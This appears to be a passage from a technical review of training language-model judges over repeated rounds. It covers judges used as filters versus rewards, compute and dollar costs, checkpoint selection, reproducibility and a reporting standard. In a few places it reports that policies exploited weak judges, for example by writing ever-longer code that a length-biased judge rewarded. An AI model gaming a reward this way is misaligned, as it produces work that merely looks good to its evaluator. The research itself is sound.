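- Every model belongs to the Qwen3 family, and the main experiments cover only creative writing.
- Their error estimates don't include the variation between repeated training runs.

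A larger Qwen3 model also compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies and chose the answer-only story in 42, close to an even split. High ratings didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy opened with the same line.

The earlier *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite. Policies trained by judges without reasoning exploited them severely, while policies trained by reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, which is itself a reasoning model. In both experiments, policies scored higher when the judge that trained them worked more like the gold judge, which may mean that each gold judge favors policies trained by judges similar to itself. Training length could matter too, since the gains from reasoning judges became rapid only after 700 to 1,000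 steps, and most of the runs by Raychev and colleagues ended at about 460.

The benefit of a stronger judge also varies. Raychev and colleagues found that doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with a gain of about 136 rating points. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), by contrast, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that judged its own answers did nearly as well as it did when trained with much larger judges.

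### Filtering and reinforcement learning need different judges

A judge can contribute to training as a filter, which picks good answers from a fixed pool, or as a reward in reinforcement learning, where it scores every new answer. A calculation with invented numbers shows how their needs differ. Suppose that 30% of a policy's answers are good and that a developer has two judges:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
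|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 50% | 95% |
| Bad answers accepted | 2% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 88% |
| Share of accepted answers that are good | 91% | 73% |
| Groups of eight with identical rewards | 24% | 2% |

The strict judge is less accurate but makes the better filter. It rejects half the good answers, but the developer can replace them by sampling more. In GRPO, the same strictness wastes more groups, because every answer in them gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. The lenient judge avoids this but rewards more bad answers, which the policy may learn to produce more often.

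*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures both a judge's accuracy and how often it gives tied rewards within a group of answers. Ties are common. On JETTS, judges that rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5 often gave several the top score, and the most lenient gave all ten answers the same high score.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, distinguishes these qualities in an agent that evaluates whole software projects. The team tried five versions of the agent's instructions on 104 tasks, with up to four projects per task, and compared the agent's scores with the results of existing software tests.

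| Instructions | Chose the best project (%) | Average loss from its choice | Agreement in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 57.9 | 0.086 | 0.379 |
| Version 2 | 63.9 | 0.088 | 0.420 |
| Version 3 | 62.4 | 0.081 | 0.440 |
| Version 4 | 67.4 | 0.089 | 0.473 |
| Version 5 | 59.6 | 0.098 | 0.471 |

The loss is the gap in test score between the best project and the chosen one. Agreement in ranking is Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the test results. Version 4 chose the best project most often, but its wrong choices scored far enough below the best that version 3 had a lower average loss. Version 5 ranked projects almost as well as version 4 but chose the best one much less often. With about 100 tasks, some of these differences may be due to chance.

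For filtering, the team also measured the average test score of all projects rated above a threshold. Version 4 did best at moderate thresholds. A filter doesn't need to rank the rejected projects correctly, while a reward has to distinguish among poor answers as well as among good ones.

A judge's bias can also do more damage in reinforcement learning than in filtering. When the Qwen team trained a policy to build web pages, judges that saw only the code and fixed screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the policy learned to write more and more of it. A filter with the same bias can't choose a page longer than those already in the pool. The team got better results from a judge that clicked through each page in a browser. This judge also worked well as a filter, and training a model on the best of four pages raised its score in human evaluation from 78 to 84.

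### Successive rounds of one judge in use

No published study appears to have compared how well judges from successive rounds of one training run choose answers or train policies. Lin and colleagues scored all four rounds of their image judge, but only on benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues tested a single version of Self-Taught Evaluator. Wolf and colleagues followed the policies through four rounds, but with retrained reward models rather than a judge.

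Xu and colleagues found that FARE's verdicts depended steadily less on the order of the answers as training progressed. For the 20-billion-parameter version, FARE-20B, the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders rose from 78% to 83%. One more round of training on 15,000 pairs of coding answers raised FARE-20B's accuracy at judging software tests by 10.5 points. Both results come from fixed pairs, and the extra round added new data from the domain being tested.

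A developer who has kept the judge from each round could run them all on JETTS without generating new answers, because the benchmark supplies ten saved and graded answers per question. Testing the judges as rewards would require training a separate policy with each one, ideally several times. The self-distilled judge's developers avoided even one set of these runs because of the expense and used their tournament instead.

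## What each round costs

Most of the computing in a judge-training round goes into writing traces, and the developer throws most of them away. Wang and colleagues drew 308,730 judgments in each round of Self-Taught Evaluators and kept at most 20,582, one per example. The counts for the other repeatedly trained judges are similar or larger:

| Judge | Examples per round | Traces per example | Traces per round |
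|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluators | 20,582 | 15 | 308,730 |
| EvalPlanner, first DPO round | 5,000 | 40 | 200,000 |
| EvalPlanner, second DPO round | 16,729 | 40 | up to 669,160 |
| FARE-8B | 50,000 | 4 | 200,000 |
| FARE-20B | 250,000 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

These methods differ in whether they reuse examples across rounds. Wang and colleagues sample the same examples again in every round, so five rounds take about 1.5 million judgments. Saha and colleagues split their questions between two rounds, so EvalPlanner needs only slightly more traces than the one-round version trained on all the questions. (In the second round, the model writes five complete traces per question, 84,000 in total, just to obtain its plans.) FARE also uses each example only once, so its 2.5 million examples need at most 10 million traces, regardless of the number of rounds.

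A recipe that keeps one correct trace per example could also sample far fewer traces. Instead of always drawing 15, the developer could stop at the first correct trace, which is statistically no different from one picked at random among the correct ones. If a judge has a 90% chance of a correct verdict on nine pairs in ten and a 2% chance on the rest, it would need an average of 2.3 draws per pair with a limit of 15, about 85% fewer than always drawing 15. DPO benefits less because it also needs a wrong trace, and those are rare on easy pairs.

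### A worked example

Wang and colleagues say that they studied accuracy and not computing requirements, so the cost of their rounds has to be estimated. The example below follows their recipe in round numbers:

- The judge has 70 billion parameters and trains on 20,000 pairs. Each input, with the instructions, question and both answers, is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).
- The judge writes 15 traces of 500 tokens per pair. Training makes two passes over one correct trace per pair.
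- Generating or reading a token takes 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes 6, because the trainer must also compute how to change the weights.
- An Nvidia H100 GPU can perform about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. It achieves 10% of that when generating text and 40% when reading or training. These percentages are assumptions. Generation is less efficient because the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

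The sampling then takes

$$\frac{20{,}000\times 15\times 500\times 2\times 7\times 10^{10}}{10^{14}} = 2.1\times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds},$$

or 58 GPU-hours. Reading the inputs adds 2 GPU-hours if the software processes each one once and reuses the result for all 15 traces. Training covers 60 million tokens, counting inputs and both passes, and takes 17.5 GPU-hours. The total is about 78 GPU-hours.

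Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At the March price, a round costs $183. The table shows how the cost changes for a smaller judge and for a reasoning model that writes traces ten times as long.

| Judge | Tokens per trace | Sampling (GPU-hours) | Training (GPU-hours) | One round (dollars) | Five rounds (dollars) |
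|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 500 | 60 | 18 | 183 | 914 |
| 8B | 500 | 7 | 2 | 21 | 104 |
| 70B | 5,000 | 585 | 70 | 1,540 | 7,700 |
| 8B | 5,000 | 67 | 8 | 176 | 880 |

The figures for long traces are probably too low. The 2-FLOP rule leaves out the work of attending to earlier tokens, which grows with trace length. Long traces also take up more GPU memory, so the GPU can generate fewer at once and runs less efficiently.

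The price is uncertain too, since a developer who needs GPUs for a day can't get the one-year rate. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time at 5.97 dollars per GPU-hour, and Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2.20 to 12.29 dollars. At the top of that range, the 70B judge's round with short traces costs about 960 dollars. If generation achieved only 3% of the GPU's peak speed, the round would take 214 GPU-hours instead of 78.

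DPO training costs more per example because the trainer processes two traces and runs the reference model on both. A scalar reward model costs much less because it generates no traces. Two passes over the same 20,000 pairs would take about 12 GPU-hours, or $27.

A second round of training on existing answer pairs avoids the work of creating them. Before training began, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort a large pool of user requests into categories, then write a good and a bad answer to each request they selected. Later rounds reuse those pairs. Xu and colleagues drew up to 20 answers per question from 12 models to build part of FARE's training set.

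### Rounds compared with human labels

Five rounds of the 70B example cost about 900 dollars, which would pay for 10,000 human labels at 9 cents each. A careful comparison of long answers surely costs more than 9 cents. If each one took five minutes at 20 dollars an hour, 10,000 would cost about 16,700 dollars, 18 times as much as the five rounds.

On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues' judge scored 83.9 after one round of training on constructed pairs and 86.0 after two. A judge trained for one round on about 10,000 human-labeled examples scored 85.6. By this rough comparison, the second round on constructed pairs raised the score slightly more than switching to human labels would have, at about 1% of the cost under the assumed prices. But the judge trained on human labels scored higher in the Reasoning category, at 86.7 against 81.7. Developers can also reuse human labels to train later judges,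 and public datasets such as HelpSteer2 are free to download.

Language models can supply fresh labels more cheaply. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) retrained a reward model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. In each of three rounds, the current policy wrote one solution per question, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 marked the steps. This took only about 7,500 queries per round. The reward model got better at finding wrong steps, and by the third round it beat PURE-PRM-7B, a reward model trained on a large public set of step labels. It still trailed the Qwen team's best step-scoring reward model.

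### Delays, storage and staff time

FARE provides direct evidence that switching between sampling and training itself takes time. Xu and colleagues used rounds of 50,000 examples for the 8B judge and 250,000 for the 20B judge. They chose the larger rounds for speed, because fewer rounds meant fewer resets of the model for sampling. Dividing the dataset by the round size gives about 50 rounds for the smaller judge and 10 for the larger.

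The FLOP count doesn't explain why FARE-20B used larger rounds. It uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs less than half as much arithmetic per token as FARE-8B. With 128 examples per update, the larger rounds let FARE-20B go through about 1,950 updates before sampling new traces, compared with about 390 for FARE-8B, so its traces became more outdated. Xu and colleagues don't report how this affected accuracy.

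Part of the delay comes from using separate programs for generation and training. Wang et al. and Saha et al. both generate traces with vLLM and train with fairseq2, so they must move the new weights from one to the other after each round. A 70B model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and training all of them needs roughly a terabyte of GPU memory, or about 16 GPUs in practice. On 16 GPUs, the 70B round with short traces takes about five hours, or 80 GPU-hours. If each round has two switches and each leaves the GPUs idle for half an hour, that adds 16 GPU-hours, or a fifth. The same delays would nearly double the GPU-hours for an 8B judge's round on eight GPUs.

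Storage and evaluation add less. The text of 309,000 traces fills less than a gigabyte, though ten checkpoints of a 70B judge fill 1.4 terabytes. Saha and colleagues test each checkpoint on 300 pairs in both orders, so ten checkpoints require 6,000 judgments, 3% of the number of traces in EvalPlanner's first DPO round.

Staff time can easily cost more than all of this. Someone has to check that the filter reads verdicts correctly, that "A" and "B" verdicts remain balanced, and that the new judge shows no strange new behavior. A filter mistake in one round affects the model that writes the next round's data. If these checks take four hours at 100 dollars an hour, they cost 400 dollars, which is more than twice the cost of the 70B judge's GPU time and 19 times that of the 8B judge's.

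Rounds also have to run one after another. Five of the 70B rounds would occupy 16 GPUs for about a day, plus any delays. With more GPUs, a developer could instead run five single-round experiments at once, each with a different loss or data mixture. Earlier comparisons suggest that these choices can matter as much as another round.

### The cost of online training

The compute comparisons with online reinforcement learning come from policies trained on mathematics, so they apply to judges only by analogy. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with six rounds of DPO on about 8,000 questions, using four A800 GPUs. Each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and 1 hour of training, so sampling took about 70% of the time, close to the 77% in the worked example.

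| Policy | Training | GPU-hours | Average score on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | | 32.0 |
| DPO-VP (Tu and colleagues) | Six DPO rounds | 72–84 (A800) | 48.2 |
| PURE-VR | Online | 192 (A100) | 47.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Online | 1,152 (H100) | 46.9 or 48.8 |

Tu and colleagues report both scores for SimpleRL-Zero in different parts of their paper. They also compare their policy with DPO-R1-Zero, which scored 47.0, but that policy used iterative DPO too.

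These scores are too close to rank the methods. Two of the five tests are small mathematics competitions, and one more correct answer on the 40-question one raises the overall average by half a point, which is DPO-VP's entire lead over PURE-VR. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, DPO-VP scored 74.8, compared with 79.8 for PURE-VR and 78.0 for SimpleRL-Zero.

The savings also depend on which online system DPO-VP is compared with. It used about 14 to 16 times fewer GPU-hours than SimpleRL-Zero, and on slower GPUs. It used a little less than half as many as PURE-VR, which ran on similar hardware. Tu and colleagues note that the whole process fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. They say it takes two days in one place and about three in another, and their timings per round support the longer figure. For a small team, training on a single GPU may matter more than the total GPU-hours.

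A more direct comparison also found a saving of about half. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Vasile (2025), in *RoiRL*, trained small policies on 400 mathematics problems without known answers. In each round, the policy wrote ten solutions per problem, and the most common answer served as the label. The simpler of two versions used supervised training on the solutions that matched this label. The other gave every solution some weight, to imitate the online objective. TTRL, the online method used for comparison, combined the same kind of majority vote with GRPO.

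On one A100, a round took 1.8 hours with the simpler version and 2.5 hours with the other. One online pass with the same number of generated solutions took 4.7 hours. The offline versions were faster because they could generate solutions to many problems together and didn't need a reference model. They also scored higher than TTRL in most tests. However, TTRL ran with a standard library's default settings, and a better-tuned online system might have been faster and more accurate.

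RoiRL also shows how later rounds can waste samples. When Arzhantsev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its ten solutions to each problem quickly became nearly identical. Training stopped only after more than five rounds without improvement, or after 15 rounds in total. With the simpler version, the six unproductive rounds needed to trigger the first condition would take 11 hours.

### What successive rounds buy

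The worked example closely matches Self-Taught Evaluators, so it gives a rough price per point gained on RewardBench. The last column adds four hours of staff time per round.

| Round | Points gained | Dollars per point, GPUs only | Dollars per point, with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 22 | 69 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 87 | 278 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 122 | 389 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 915 | 2,915 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 305 | 972 |

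The table lists the same cost for every round, although Mixtral wrote the first round's traces. Each point gained in the second round cost four times as much as in the first, but that is still cheap for most developers. The first three rounds produced 12.1 of the 12.9 points for 60% of the money. The gains in the last two rounds are within sampling error, so their true cost per point could be much higher or lower.

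EvalPlanner's experiments let us compare a training round with other ways to spend the same money. The estimates below use the worked example's token counts and GPU speeds and assume 64 pairs per DPO update.

| Change to EvalPlanner | Points gained | Extra GPU-hours | Dollars per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 traces per question instead of 12 (2,500 questions) | 1.7 | 14 | 19 |
| Two DPO rounds instead of one (all questions) | 1.4 | 91 | 153 |
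| 16,729 more questions in a single DPO round | 0.2 | 130 | 1,530 |

Drawing more traces per question gave by far the largest gain per GPU-hour, although that experiment started from a lower score, where gains are easier. The second DPO round took a lot of GPU time, mainly for training, which could run for another 1,000 updates. It still gave a much larger gain per GPU-hour than adding questions to a single round. A developer with limited GPU time should therefore try drawing more traces in the first round before running a second.

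A developer can also use extra computing time to run the judge instead of training it further. Wang and colleagues had their final judge evaluate each pair 32 times and took the most common verdict, which raised its RewardBench score from 88.3 to 88.7. The fifth training round had added 0.6 points, and both gains are within sampling error. Voting adds 31 judgments to every comparison, so after about 10,000 comparisons the extra judgments outnumber those generated in a training round.

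## Reproducing a result that took several rounds

Anyone repeating a single round of judge training can start with the same public model and labeled pairs as the original developer. But the second round trains on traces from the first-round judge, so if the rerun's first judge differs slightly from the original, the data for the second and third rounds will differ too. A score published after three rounds therefore depends on three sets of random samples and three choices of checkpoint, as well as the recipe in the paper.

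### How differences build up

Two runs with different random seeds produce different traces, and even runs with the same seed may not match. Computers round when they do arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Inference software processes requests in batches, and the order of the additions can change with the batch size. The resulting differences slightly shift the next-token probabilities and occasionally change which token the model picks. The rest of the trace then follows from that token.

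Suppose, for illustration, that this happens once in 10,000 tokens. A 500-token trace then has about a 5% chance of differing between two otherwise identical runs, and a 5,000-token trace has a 39% chance. EvalPlanner's first DPO round uses 200,000 traces, so at 500 tokens each, nearly 10,000 would differ. Most of these would probably end in the same verdict, but some wouldn't, and the script would build different DPO pairs.

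Different data need not produce a better or worse judge. Let $d_t$ be the gap in benchmark score between a rerun and the original after round $t$. A simple model of how the gap develops is

$$d_t = a\,d_{t-1} + e_t,\qquad \mathrm{SD}(d_T)=\sigma\sqrt{1+a^2+\dots+a^{2(T-1)}},$$

where $a$ is the share of an earlier gap that survives the next round, and $e_t$ is a new random difference with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 points and gaps survive in full ($a=1$), the standard deviation grows to 0.87 points after three rounds and 1.12 after five. If half of each gap survives, it stays below 0.6 points however many rounds follow.

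Fixed labels should keep $a$ below 1, because the filter removes wrong verdicts no matter which judge wrote them. Restarting each round from the seed model should lower $a$ further, but EvalPlanner carries its weights over from one round to the next. Loops in which the model generates its own labels can magnify differences. For example, in the simplified self-rewarding loop that squares the odds each round, any gap in log-odds doubles every round. No published judge experiment appears to have measured $a$.

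Random sampling can also affect the data before the first round. To select the examples that start Think-J's training, Huang and colleagues ran judge models three times on each candidate pair and kept pairs with at least one wrong verdict. This cut about 10,000 pairs to 1,496, and further filters for diversity and accuracy left 707. A judge that gets a certain pair right 90% of the time has a 27% chance of making at least one mistake in three tries, so a rerun would drop most such pairs that the first run kept. Sharing the 707 examples, rather than only the selection procedure, avoids this problem.

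### What a developer needs to keep

| Item | To repeat one round | To repeat three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Seed model | Seed model and the judge chosen after each round |
| Traces | One set, including rejected traces | Three sets |
| Filter | Code, prompts and labels | Every version used |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, length limit, random seed, software version | The same for each round |
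| Training | Loss, $\beta$, learning rate, batch size, data order, random seed | Also the starting weights and reference model in each round |
| Checkpoint choice | Validation pairs, selection rule, score of every checkpoint | The same for each round |

(Top-p is a sampling setting that excludes the least likely tokens.)

A developer who only wants to check the last step needs less. If a recipe restarts from the seed model, as Self-Taught Evaluators does, the developer can retrain the final judge from the seed weights and the final round's traces. For EvalPlanner, the developer needs the first-round judge's weights and the second round's traces. Neither check covers variation from earlier rounds, so success wouldn't show that the whole loop gives a similar result each time.

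Published settings are often incomplete. Saha and colleagues list the learning rate, number of passes, sequence length and random seed for DPO, but not $\beta$ or the number of GPUs. Their training software spreads the data across the GPUs, so the number of GPUs helps determine how many pairs go into each update. Wang and colleagues choose checkpoints by "a combination of pairwise judgment accuracy and position bias" without giving the weight of each. They also describe building the answer pairs before the loop begins, but another sentence could mean that each round's model generates new pairs. Someone rebuilding the judge would have to guess, and in a repeated loop the guess would affect every later dataset.

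### Choosing one of ten checkpoints

EvalPlanner's checkpoint choice is a good example of how chance enters a multi-round result. Saha and colleagues save up to ten checkpoints per round and compare them on 300 validation pairs. If a checkpoint's true accuracy is 85%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{300}}=0.021,$$

or 2.1 points. They judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of verdicts, but the second verdict on a pair adds less information than a verdict on a new pair. The standard error is therefore somewhere between 1.5 and 2.1 points.

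If all ten checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest score will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 2.1 points, the top-scoring checkpoint would look about 3.2 points better than it is.

In practice the errors are far from independent. The checkpoints come from the same run, are tested on the same 300 questions and give the same answer to most of them. An unusually easy validation set raises all ten scores without favoring any one checkpoint. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two checkpoints, the expected excess is $1.54\,\mathrm{SE}\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

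| Correlation between checkpoints | Expected excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 |

This excess appears in the validation score but not in the RewardBench score, which comes from different questions. For a single-round judge, it does little harm as long as nobody reports the validation score as the result. In a repeated loop, the selected checkpoint also generates the next round's traces. A checkpoint from step 900 has trained three times as long as one from step 300 and may make fewer mistakes, so it may yield fewer and different DPO pairs.

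The choice of checkpoint can also be wrong. If one checkpoint is truly a point better than another and $\rho$ is 0.8, the worse one gets the higher validation score about 22% of the time. Two rounds with ten checkpoints each allow 100 combinations, and Saha and colleagues report the result of one of them.

Using 1,200 validation pairs would halve the standard error, making the choice of checkpoint more reliable. Testing ten checkpoints on each pair in both orders would take 24,000 judgments, only 12% of the number of traces in the first DPO round. The developer could also start the second round from each of the two best checkpoints and report how much the final judges differ.

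### How much scores vary

None of the four main papers on repeatedly trained judges gives a standard deviation across complete training runs, but the FARE experiments allow a rough estimate. Xu and colleagues trained five versions of each judge, varying the share of training examples without written reasoning from 30% to 70%. As the share increased, the 20B judge's average on five pairwise benchmarks was 72.5, 70.8, 72.0, 72.6 and 71.6. The scores fall, rise and fall again, which looks more like noise than a steady effect. If the share made no difference, these scores would imply a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs.

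The 8B judge varied more on ProcessBench, a test of finding the wrong step in a mathematical solution. Its five scores ranged from 52.1 to 58.0, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The setting probably caused some of that spread, so both figures may overstate the noise. Xu and colleagues chose the final shares using the same benchmarks as their main results, which gives the chosen versions a small advantage.

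Two versions of the 8B judge also score differently. With 40% of examples lacking reasoning, the version in this experiment averages 61.1 on the pairwise benchmarks, while the final FARE-8B averages 66.0 with the same share. The two runs must differ in some other way, perhaps in the amount of training, but Xu and colleagues don't say how.

Wang and colleagues' paper has a similar discrepancy. One table gives a RewardBench score of 81.4 for a first-round judge trained on answers and judgments from Llama-3-70B. Another gives 83.5 for a judge trained on constructed pairs that, according to the caption, Llama-3-70B also generated. The 2.1-point difference is as large as the gain from the second round, and a different rule for choosing checkpoints might explain it.

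Different research groups' tests of the same judge can disagree by even more:

| Judge | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | RewardBench | 82.2 (Wang and colleagues) | 84.0 (Saha and colleagues) |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, Llama 3.1 version | RM-Bench | 65.3 (Huang and colleagues) | 73.6 (Saha and colleagues) |
| CompassJudger 32B | RM-Bench | 69.4 (Huang and colleagues) | 80.1 (Xu and colleagues) |
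| GPT-4o | RM-Bench | 68.8 (Huang and colleagues) | 80.1 (Xu and colleagues) |

Huang and colleagues' RM-Bench scores are 8 to 11 points lower for all three judges, so the main cause is probably a difference in prompts or scoring, though the two groups may also have tested different releases of GPT-4o. On RewardBench, most of the 1.8-point gap comes from the Safety category, where the untrained Llama scored 76.3 in one paper and 82.8 in the other. Even 1.8 points is more than the 1.4 points that separate EvalPlanner's two-round and one-round versions. To measure the gain from a round, a developer has to test the judges before and after it with exactly the same setup.

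### What the main papers provide

| Judge | Repeated training runs | Material for repeating the rounds | Tests by other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluators | None reported | Prompts, settings, one random seed | Llama 3.1 version only |
| EvalPlanner | None reported, but two 70B seed models | Prompts, most settings, one random seed | None known |
| FARE | None reported, but two sizes | Names of source datasets, prompts, settings | RM-Bench, with a lower score |
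| Think-J | None in the main paper | Link to code | None known |

None of these papers describes a release of the traces and weights from every round, and nobody appears to have independently retrained any of the judges through all its rounds. Wang and colleagues do repeat some evaluations, such as HelpSteer2, where they average scores over three random seeds. This shows how much one trained judge's scores vary between tests, but not how much the judge itself might vary if it were retrained with the same recipe.

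Other groups have tested the Llama 3.1 version of Self-Taught Evaluators, which scores 90.0 on RewardBench. Those tests don't fill this gap because the published five-round series starts from Llama 3 and ends at 88.3. For EvalPlanner and J1, Xu and colleagues reuse published scores and leave blanks on two benchmarks that the original papers didn't cover.

Small slips in papers can also mislead someone trying to repeat the work. Wang and colleagues attribute the 88.7 score with majority voting to the third-round judge in their text but to the fifth-round judge in their table. Xu and colleagues say in one place that FARE-8B starts from gpt-oss-20B, which has more than twice as many parameters as FARE-8B, and in another that it starts from Qwen3-8B-Base. A released configuration file would settle such questions.

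### FARE's choice of seed model

The choice of seed model can matter as much as the training loop. Xu and colleagues judged the standard release of Qwen3-8B to be over-trained. They cite Qwen team members, who said publicly that the post-trained Qwen3 models are hard to fine-tune further and recommended starting from the base models. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.

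Base models don't reliably write usable judgments, so Xu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on correct judgments from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. FARE's own rounds started from this cold-start checkpoint. The 8B judge therefore learned partly from a teacher, although Xu and colleagues had decided against using a teacher's traces for the main training. Someone repeating the work would also need the larger model's judgments.

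The apparent benefit of the loop depends on which starting model serves as the baseline:

| Model | Average of five pairwise benchmarks | Same verdict in both orders (%) | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start checkpoint | 57.4 | 72.6 | 38.3 |
| Standard Qwen3-8B | 61.1 | 74.0 | 56.7 |
| FARE-8B | 66.0 | 82.3 | 63.5 |

On ProcessBench, FARE-8B gained 25.2 points over the model it was trained from, but only 6.8 over the model a developer could have downloaded. The 25.2-point gain measures what the training added, but the 6.8-point gain is more relevant to someone deciding whether to train a judge.

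Xu and colleagues don't report scores for a FARE judge trained from the standard release, so we don't know how large the problem they were avoiding is. They suggest that a short period of general instruction training before the judge training might help further, but they didn't test this. A developer who applied their loop to a different post-trained model might see smaller gains, or none, even if they implemented it correctly.

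EvalPlanner's results from two Llama seed models are partly reassuring. The final judges scored almost the same on RewardBench but 5.7 points apart on JudgeBench, so agreement on one benchmark doesn't guarantee agreement on another.

### Online training is harder to replay

Online reinforcement learning has the same problem with model-written data, only more often. EvalPlanner draws traces from two models, while a GRPO run of 150 updates can draw them from 150. Results can also depend heavily on the algorithm. In the Think-J experiments on Llama, REINFORCE++, another online algorithm, came within 0.1 points of GRPO on RewardBench, while PPO fell far behind both. Each score seems to come from a single run, so part of the difference could be chance.

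Offline rounds leave behind datasets, so other people can read the rejected traces, look for wrong labels, count how many questions the filter dropped, or try a different loss without sampling again. The traces take up little storage, so there is little reason to delete them.

A developer can also save the samples from an online run, but they are less useful for new experiments. If someone changes the learning rate, for example, the saved samples soon stop matching what the new model would write. In an offline loop this mismatch arises only between rounds, so a developer can still run a controlled experiment on fixed data up to the end of the current round. Two or three offline rounds are therefore harder to reproduce than one, but probably easier than an online run.

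### A reporting standard for repeated rounds

A paper that reports a gain from repeated rounds should do the following:

1. *Repeat the whole loop.* Run it at least three times from the seed model with different random seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation after every round. Three runs give only a rough estimate, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be half as large or six times as large. Eight runs narrow this to between about two-thirds and twice the estimate.
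2. *Release each round's data.* Include the rejected traces, the filter code and the number of examples that the filter removed.
3. *Identify every model in the chain.* State which weights each round started from, which model wrote the traces and which served as the DPO reference. Share the weights if the license allows it.
4. *Show the checkpoint choice.* Give the selection rule and the validation score of every checkpoint, and keep the final test questions out of the decision.
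5. *Test all rounds in one setup.* Evaluate the seed model and every later judge with the same prompts, answer orders and software version.
6. *Include a single-round baseline.* Match its questions, updates and sampling as closely as possible to those of the repeated loop, and repeat it the same number of times.
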